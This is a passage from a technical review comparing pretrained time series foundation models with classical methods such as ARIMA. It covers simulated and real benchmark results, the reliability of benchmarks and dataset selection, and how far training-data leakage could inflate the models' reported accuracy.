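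For the process that levels off, three pretrained models wrongly predicted a decline. With 200 values of history, the series had already flattened near 200 when the forecasts began, but by step 48 the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. Nothing in the study explains the decline.

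### Real monthly series

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory also used 1,000 monthly series from M4, all with at least 120 training values. They forecast the competition's official 18-month test period from the full history, and again from only the last 24 or 48 months. The mean MASEs were:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
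| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

On M4 with the full history, TimesFM-3 tied with the classical average and was 1% ahead of ARIMA. With two years of data it beat ARIMA by 11%, far less than the 42% on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series. Seasonal naive was the best method on the simulated series with two cycles but the worst on M4 with two years of data, so a rule of using it for short histories would have failed there.

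The best M4 entries from 2018 still beat the pretrained models on OWA, the competition's own measure. FFORMA scored 0.831 and Smyl's hybrid 0.848, followed by TiRex at 0.855, Chronos-2 at 0.860, TimesFM-3 at 0.862, the classical average at 0.868 and ARIMA at 0.891. These gaps are small for a sample of 1,000 series, and the pretrained models may have been trained on some M4 data.

A second test used 101 monthly US economic series and the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, which came after TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not significant, and their medians were close (0.411 and 0.426). On a few series, TimesFM-3 extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates, and this raised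 its mean. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so this is a small test despite the number of series.

Chronos-2 also had little advantage over classical models on economic data when it used only a series' own past. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of Germany's consumer price index and found that Chronos-2 performed about as well as automatic ARIMA, ETS and a tuned Theta when it forecast each component separately. When it forecast related products together, it beat ARIMA and ETS on most components. That gain came from the related series, which the classical models did not have.

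### Trends, cycles and leading indicators

Testing models on very simple series can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark average hides. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTimeBench, built from 28 basic processes such as straight lines, waves and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto were each given 208 values of every series and scored on their forecasts of the next 48.

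Chronos-2 handled many of these series well. Its error was about 1% of the historical mean's error on straight lines, 3% on a sawtooth wave and 4% on a square wave. Its error was much larger on exponential growth, at 24% of the historical mean's and 37% of the naive rule's, even though a straight-line fit to the logarithms would continue that pattern almost exactly. The true series changed nearly twice as much from step to step as the forecast did.

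Ghoroghchian and colleagues also report that all three models' forecasts are biased towards the historical mean. Across trends and cycles, the forecast was on the same side of the actual outcome as the mean 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, where 50% would indicate no bias. This measure ignores the size of the error, so a model can score high even when its errors are tiny, as Chronos-2 did on straight lines (98%).

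The most serious failure involved leading indicators, which are series that move before the target does. The team gave each model a second series that ran exactly 48 steps ahead of the target, so copying the latest 48 values of that series would have given a forecast with zero error. On random walks, the second series only lowered Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive rule.

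Chronos-2 seems to have trouble working out a long delay between two series, but it can use covariates in other circumstances. When the second series had no lead but the model received that series' future values directly, the forecasts were almost perfect. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2 reduced quantile error relative to seasonal naive by 47.0% with the covariates and 40.9% without them (Shchur et al.).

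The team then compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained for each task. The first task was to forecast the flow of the Delaware River 14 hours ahead, with readings from a gauge 100 miles away and a lag of roughly 14 hours between the two. The second was an artificial one in which the covariate contained future NVIDIA share prices. The MASEs were:

| Task | Method | Without the leading series | With it |
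|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| River flow | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA share price | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| NVIDIA share price | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

DLinear gained far more from the leading series than Chronos-2 did. On the river task, the extra data only brought DLinear level with Chronos-2, which had been better when neither model had it. Neither test included ARIMA, but an ARIMAX model could use the same relationship if the analyst knew the delay and added the other gauge's reading from 14 hours earlier as a covariate.

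Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on new data, corrected some of these faults one at a time. Training Chronos-2 on exponential series cut its percentage error on them by more than half. Training it on noisy series with leading indicators cut the error by 17%, a modest gain given that a perfect forecast was possible. Training it on all the processes together cut the error by only about 5%, and the model still made poor use of leading indicators.

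Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the network's design limits it, because improving at some tasks made it worse at others. But the separate gains show that the design can represent at least some of these patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that longer or different fine-tuning might help.

### Are the classical baselines too weak?

Rob Hyndman, who helped design the automatic ARIMA procedure that Ebrahim and El-Kotory used, sees no proof yet that pretrained models are more accurate in general, though he accepts that they change how organisations produce forecasts (*Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, 2026). He cites a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that papers on these models often left out classical methods, chose them selectively or implemented them badly. A typical fault was testing single classical models where the original studies had used combinations.

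This last criticism mostly doesn't apply to the fev-bench results, because they include a strong ensemble. The ensemble failed to run on four of the 100 tasks, and Shchur and colleagues gave it seasonal naive's score on those. If it had done as well on those four as on the other 96, its error reduction would rise from 16.4% to about 17.0%, still less than half of Chronos-2's 35.5%.

A more important weakness is that the classical methods tested are not well suited to much of the data. About half of fev-bench's 96 datasets are hourly or finer, and only 15 are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Hourly data often have both daily and weekly cycles, so TBATS or harmonic regression would be a more suitable classical baseline there than seasonal ARIMA or ETS. Shchur and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed when they weighted each frequency equally, but this doesn't show how large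 the pretrained models' lead would be on monthly data alone, or against methods that can handle several seasonal periods.

*Foundation or Formula?* gives Hyndman and Bergmeir some direct support. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 values, ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in StatsForecast, a Python program, more than twice its 1.04 in R. StatsForecast's search chose a seasonal pattern that barely changed, while R's let the pattern adapt. TimesFM-3 scored 1.12 on the same series, so whether it beat ETS depended on which software ran ETS.

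But better baselines did not always reduce the lead. Ebrahim and El-Kotory added a tuned version of Theta, the Comb benchmark from M4 and a second classical average to their simulations, and TimesFM-3 still beat tuned Theta and Comb in almost every significant comparison. These methods also relied on fixed seasonal patterns, so they failed in some of the same ways as Theta.

The objection is therefore strongest for monthly business and economic series, where well-run classical methods have matched pretrained models. On hourly and other high-frequency data, pretrained models have outperformed the classical methods tested so far by a wide margin, but it is not yet known how much of that margin would remain against classical methods better suited to such data.

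### The practical case for pretrained models

Even where accuracy is equal, a pretrained model can save work. Hyndman considers this a real change, especially for organisations without statisticians, because one model can forecast a new dataset without anyone choosing, fitting and maintaining a model for each series. It can also be faster than ARIMA. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's timings on series of 96 values, automatic ARIMA would take about 40 minutes to forecast a thousand series on one processor core. TimesFM-3 would take 47 seconds on an ordinary 12-thread processor, or 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card. ETS would take under two minutes and Theta nine seconds, so the speed advantage is mainly over automatic ARIMA.

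Consistency also matters when nobody can inspect every series. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's gap to the best model on each task averaged 4.5%, compared with 10.5% for the next best model. These averages don't rule out large failures like those in the simulations.

ARIMA is easier to check when a forecast goes wrong, because an analyst can examine its coefficients and errors. Prediction intervals need checking with either approach. In the simulations, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80 to 83% of outcomes on average at each length. On the M4 series, they contained 76.5%, while the classical average's intervals contained 80.1%.

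Google licenses TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only. The licences for Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 allow commercial use, but both models had more severe worst cases in the simulations than TimesFM-3, whose worst case was mild.

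## Do results on one benchmark carry over to other data?

Results on one benchmark often do not carry over to other data. On the long-horizon benchmark that dominated research on transformers from 2021, a one-layer linear model beat the transformers of the time. Later models that were reported as the best lost first place when researchers tested more datasets and tuned every model. Results for pretrained models may also fail to carry over, because their training data may contain the test series or other series that moved with them. This leakage can't help ARIMA, which is fitted only to past values of the series it forecasts.

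### Nine datasets, most with a daily cycle

The 2021 paper on Informer, a transformer model for long forecasts, helped establish the benchmark. The benchmark's nine datasets cover hourly road traffic, hourly electricity use, ten-minute weather readings, daily exchange rates, weekly flu cases and readings from two electrical transformers. The transformer readings make up four of the nine (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2), because each transformer has an hourly dataset and a 15-minute dataset.

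*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that stable cycles dominate most of these series and continue unchanged from the training period into the test period. A model can then score well by learning one repeating pattern, so its score is little evidence of how well it would forecast after a sudden shift in level or a change in volatility.

The test periods are also short. According to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), the transformer datasets have 12 months for training, four for validation and four for testing, and the test window moves forward one step at a time. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) reports 2,785 test windows for ETTh1. Four months contain 2,880 hours, enough for 30 non-overlapping forecasts of 96 hours or four of 720 hours. Each test window overlaps almost completely with the next, so the 2,785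 windows are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

### One linear layer against the transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested about the simplest model that forecasts a whole horizon at once:

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = W\mathbf x$$

Here $\mathbf x$ contains the last 336 values of a series and $\hat{\mathbf y}$ contains the forecasts. For a horizon of 96 steps, $W$ has 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights, which all series in the dataset share. The model is a global linear autoregression that uses the direct strategy.

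A variant called DLinear splits the window into a 25-step moving average and a remainder, applies separate weights to each and adds the results. A moving average is itself a weighted sum, so the plain layer can express any rule that DLinear can. The split only makes some rules easier to learn. For a 96-step window and a 720-step horizon, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters, compared with 14 to 21 million for Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer.

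These are mean squared errors on rescaled data, for 96 steps ahead:

| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Last value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 3.755 | 0.432 |

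FEDformer was generally the best of the five transformers in the study, and DLinear beat it in 35 of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. On exchange rates, every transformer did worse than repeating the last value. The table doesn't include a seasonal naive forecast or ARIMA, so it doesn't show how DLinear compared with classical methods on the other datasets.

The linear models had one clear advantage, an input window of 336 steps against 96 for the transformers. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because longer windows reduced the linear models' errors but left the transformers' errors level or raised them. A separate experiment gave the plain linear layer only 96 steps. Its error on ETTh1 was then 0.400, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.376, but its error on exchange rates was still much lower, at 0.084 against 0.148. The longer window therefore explains the linear model's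 win on ETTh1 but not its win on exchange rates.

Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the values in the input window. On exchange-rate data, this raised the linear layer's error by 27% but hardly changed the transformers' errors, so the transformers barely used the order of past values. On ETTh1, which has a clear daily cycle, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73% and Informer's by only 2%.

The earlier papers compared transformers with recursive forecasters, which predict one step at a time. Zeng and colleagues suspect that much of the transformers' apparent gain came from forecasting all steps at once. In their tests, a linear layer that also forecasts all steps at once did better than the transformers, which fits this explanation.

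*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models learn periodicity well but generally struggle with non-periodic series and with datasets whose series have different periods. The second weakness arises because all the series share the weights $W$. If one series repeats every 24 steps and another every 30, no single set of weights can copy the right past value for both unless the window is long enough to distinguish the two series.

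### Later transformers and the search for a winner

PatchTST (2023) was the most successful early response to DLinear. It groups neighbouring values into patches, as TimesFM-3 does, and forecasts each series separately. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024) reports that its errors when forecasting 96 steps ahead were 0.149 on weather and 0.360 on traffic, 15% and 12% lower than DLinear's. At 720 steps, they were 3% and 7% lower. Transformers could therefore beat a linear layer on this benchmark, but by much less than DLinear had beaten FEDformer.

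*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of tests that each new model won in its own paper. On squared error, PatchTST won 87.5%, TimeMixer 93.8% and TimeXer 85.7%. iTransformer won 33.3%, but its share rose to 71.4% when results were averaged over horizons and over the four electricity-transformer datasets, as in the iTransformer paper.

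Brigato and colleagues then ran their own comparison of these four models and DLinear. They used 14 datasets, including brain signals, rainfall and pedestrian counts, and trained more than 3,500 networks. Each model had 40 trials to find good settings, including the length of the input window, and three final training runs. The average squared errors were:

| Model | All 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
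|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Almost all of iTransformer's lead came from MotorImagery, a single dataset of brain signals. The table omits TimeMixer because its training failed on exchange rates, which pushed its average error into the thousands. In pairwise comparisons with the other four models, DLinear had the lower error on six or seven of the 14 datasets each time, as one would expect if the models were equally good.

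The choice of horizon also changed which model won. On six of the datasets, the team dropped one of the four usual horizons at a time. TimeXer won when they left out the 96-step or 192-step horizon, DLinear when they left out 336, and iTransformer when they left out 720.

Tuning explains part of the earlier disagreement. When forecasting 96 steps ahead on the weather dataset, DLinear had an error of 0.198 with the settings that many papers apply to every model, and 0.168 after tuning, a 15% reduction. Those common settings include a 96-step input window, and Zeng and colleagues had already warned that short windows make linear models underfit. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also criticises comparing methods at only that window length. Using the same settings for every model looks fair, but it can favour some models over others.

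### Where plain autoregression stands

Brigato and colleagues included no classical methods. Saqur and colleagues did, by adding plain autoregression to published results on the transformer datasets. These are the squared errors averaged over the four horizons:

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic autoregression | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| TTM (pretrained, 2024) | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
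| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| DLinear (original results) | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.288 |
| PatchTST | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |

A type of model from the 1950s matched or beat every network here except TTM, which led by at most 5%. The comparison is rough, though, because the rows come from different papers with different settings. For example, DLinear's error on ETTh2 at 720 steps is 0.605 in its original paper, 0.839 in the rerun that supplied the PatchTST and iTransformer rows, and 0.743 in Saqur and colleagues' rerun. PatchTST and iTransformer would probably have done better with longer windows and proper tuning.

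ARIMA did much worse in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*. At 96 steps, its error was 0.239 on weather, compared with 0.176 for DLinear, and 1.448 on traffic, compared with 0.410. The most likely reason is that automatic ARIMA normally considers only a few recent values and one seasonal period, whereas DLinear's 336-hour window covers two weeks of traffic. An autoregression that still forecasts well 720 hours ahead must also use a long history. The traffic result alone would suggest that linear statistical models can't compete, even though the ETT results suggest they can.

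### Which data suit which model?

Two broader benchmarks aim to turn such differences into advice on choosing a model. According to Brigato and colleagues, TFB (2024) compared 22 statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning methods on 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 single series, and BasicTS+ (2024) compared 28 networks on 14 datasets. TFB found that linear models did better on data with strong trends or distribution shifts, and that transformers did better on data with marked patterns such as seasonality. BasicTS+ reached a similar conclusion about data with clear and unclear patterns.

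The advice from TFB and BasicTS+ did not hold when Brigato and colleagues tested it. PatchTST had a lower error than DLinear both on exchange rates, which have no clear pattern, and on pedestrian counts, which have a strong one. BasicTS+ had left PatchTST out of the corresponding part of its analysis. Each benchmark had also based its advice on a single forecast horizon, 96 steps in TFB and 336 in BasicTS+.

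The rule about seasonality doesn't carry over to monthly business data either. In the 2022 comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, the ARIMA and ETS pair handled strong seasonality in the M3 series better than the deep networks did. The number of cycles may explain the difference, since two years of hourly data contain about 730 daily cycles and the M3 series contain at most about ten yearly ones.

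### How four datasets can make a winner

If rankings change this much between datasets, a researcher can change which method wins by choosing the datasets. Luis Roque and colleagues measured this risk in 2025. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the methods Roque's team tested could appear to be the best available when compared on just four datasets that favored them. Deep networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical methods. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

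In the results of Brigato and colleagues, for example, DLinear had the lowest or joint lowest squared error on ETTm2, Australian rainfall, benzene concentration and the KDD Cup 2018 air-quality data. A paper with just these four datasets, from two or three apparently different fields, could present DLinear as the best of the five models, even though it had the worst average rank over all 14 datasets.

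This can happen without cheating. Researchers may drop a dataset because it is small or because training on it fails, and a paper is easier to publish if the new model wins. The 46% figure is what someone could achieve by deliberately choosing datasets that favor a model, so it is an upper limit on the problem, not an estimate of how many published winners are false.

### Direct and indirect leakage

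Even with carefully chosen datasets, a test of a pretrained model can also be misleading, because the model's training data may already contain information about the test data. Meyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it included related series from the same dates as the test. For example, a model trained on German share prices through the crash of March 2020 has information about American share prices in that month, even if it was never trained on them.

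Even if a benchmark keeps each series in time order, a model's training data may include the test values or similar ones. For example, training data that run to 2024 may include the 2020 values that the benchmark withholds from ARIMA.

Direct leakage is hard to rule out because model developers and benchmark designers draw on the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 datasets in training and testing 22 pretrained models and found that only 6%, about 24, had never been in any model's training or fine-tuning data. Australian electricity demand, for example, was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing all 22 models without leakage would require datasets from that 6%, but comparing one pretrained model with ARIMA only requires a dataset new to that model.

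Dataset names are a poor guide to what data a model was trained on. One widely used set of electricity data appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. The training data for Chronos include five-minute and hourly solar power data from every US state, and GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama data from the same source, at hourly and other frequencies. Some developers treat hourly and daily versions of a series as separate datasets. Meyer and colleagues count training on one version and testing on the other as leakage, since both contain the same trends and events.

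### How much can leakage help?

The clearest measurements of indirect leakage come from small experiments that did not use large pretrained models. In one, which Meyer and colleagues cite, a model trained on bus, road and train data, but not on metro data, forecast Madrid's metro ridership. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro's, so this is close to a worst case.

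Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. The average error during the crash was 190 points when the training set included index data up to the end of 2020, and 217 points when the index data stopped in 2019. The model with the later data was better in eight of ten runs, but the two were equally accurate after 1 May. Leakage is the natural explanation, but the later data also gave the model an example of a severe crash, which could have helped it forecast one on any date. Training it on a crash from another year would have separated these effects.

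Aksu and colleagues tested the effect of leakage, where test data appears in a model's training data, by comparing the original Moirai with a version trained without their test sets. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle, at the medium horizon, the largest model's mean percentage error was 33% with leakage and 85% without. The smallest model's was 75% with leakage and 77% without. Larger models seem to benefit more from leakage, perhaps because they can memorise more. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in error.

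### Planting copies in the training data

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, asked how many times a model must see a series before it forecasts that series noticeably better. They took released models and continued their training on 8,000 windows of daily US rainfall, each 576 days long. Among these they planted copies of 180 other windows, in three forms:

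- exact copies
- near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99 to the original
- blends of the original with another window

Each original appeared between one and 32 times in the data, and training passed over the data ten times, so a model saw the copies of each original 10 to 320 times. A form counted as detectable when the planted windows improved by clearly more than 400 windows that the model had never seen. The smallest detectable numbers of exposures were:

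| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small version | None | None | None |

In a second run, which scored the windows after every pass, exact copies had a detectable effect after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and after 9 in TimesFM 1.0. Neither model showed an effect after one exposure, but each test used only ten windows and could easily have missed a small gain.

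Real pretraining involves far fewer exposures. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of the rain-gauge records in Chronos's training data appeared in about one training sample, and that any particular 576-day window had only about a one in 550 chance of appearing whole. The planted copies also made up 19% of the data and came at the very end of training, with no later training to cause forgetting. All of this should have made them easier to memorise than real pretraining data.

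The team also looked for leakage in the released Chronos models. They compared 299 windows from rain gauges in the training data with 300 windows from nearby gauges outside it, covering the same years. The windows from the training data were slightly harder to forecast, even for models trained on neither group. After adjusting for difficulty, any advantage from having trained on a window was at most about 5 to 6% of the model's training loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual outcomes. The study could reliably detect an advantage of 11.5% or more.

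Two differences may explain why these effects are small and the ones for Moirai are large. First, the planted test covered only Moirai's small version, because the large version would not train stably, and the small version had also gained little from leakage in the Seattle example. Second, daily rainfall is mostly noise, so training once on a gauge's record teaches a model little except the exact numbers, whereas traffic has strong shared patterns that a model can learn from other sensors on the same roads. The rainfall result may therefore not apply to the hourly traffic and energy data on which pretrained models have their largest lead.

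### Could leakage explain the lead over ARIMA?

In the fev-bench results of Shchur and colleagues, Chronos-2's error was about 23% below the classical ensemble's. Because the benchmark averages error ratios geometrically, it is possible to work out how much leakage such a lead would take. Suppose that leakage cuts a model's error by 40% on every affected task, almost as much as in the Madrid experiment. If it affects 10 of the 100 tasks, the overall error falls by a factor of

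$$0.6^{10/100} = 0.95$$

or 5%. To produce the whole 23%, leakage of that strength would have to affect about 51 tasks. Leakage could thus exaggerate the lead, but it is unlikely to account for all of it unless the overlap is both widespread and severe.

Small leads are much less reliable. For example, a slight benefit from leakage could account for TimesFM-3's 1% lead over ARIMA on M4's monthly series. Leakage also makes the ranking among pretrained models unreliable, because they often differ by a few per cent and each has seen different data.

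### Testing on data from after training

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and testing models only on values recorded after the newest model's training data end. This prevents both kinds of leakage. Simulated series also avoid direct leakage, but they can't show how a model performs during real events.

A few tests already try to use data that the models have not seen in training. The M6 competition asked for forecasts of financial assets before the outcomes existed, though the naive forecast is hard to beat on asset prices. TempusBench takes 48 tasks from sources outside any known training collection and also proposes live tests. Fidel-TS collects new data through restricted live feeds. The most direct comparison with ARIMA is Ebrahim and El-Kotory's test on US economic data from 2025 and 2026, which found no significant difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3.

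Comparing a model's score on new data with its score on old data can also mislead. In the rainfall study, windows from after June 2024 were easier for Chronos to forecast than windows from 2010 to 2014 at the same type of gauge. The difference was about twice as large as the gap between gauges inside and outside the training data, and the two periods could be distinguished with a simple statistic, without any model. Someone looking for leakage might have concluded there was none, because the model did better on data it could not have seen.

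Running ARIMA on both periods helps correct for differences in difficulty, because ARIMA gains nothing from leakage and its error shows how hard each period is to forecast. Suppose a pretrained model's MASE falls from 0.70 on old data to 0.60 on new data, while ARIMA's falls from 0.90 to 0.66. The pretrained model's score improves, but its lead over ARIMA shrinks from 22% to 9%. Leakage in the old test would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the data that suited ARIMA. Distinguishing between these explanations requires many series and more than one new period.
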